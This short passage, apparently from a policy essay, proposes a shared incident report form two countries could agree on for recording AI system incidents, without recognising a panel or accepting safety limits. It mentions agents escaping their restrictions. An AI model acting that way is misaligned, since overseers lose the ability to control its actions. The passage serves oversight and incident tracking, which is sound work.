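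A shared incident report form might be modest enough for both countries to agree to. It would record what the system did, whether anyone had told it to, how people found out and how long they took to stop it. Neither government would have to recognise a panel or accept anyone's safety limits, and each could keep classified cases to itself. Even a partial record would let assessors count how often agents escape their restrictions, instead of relying on the few cases that became news.
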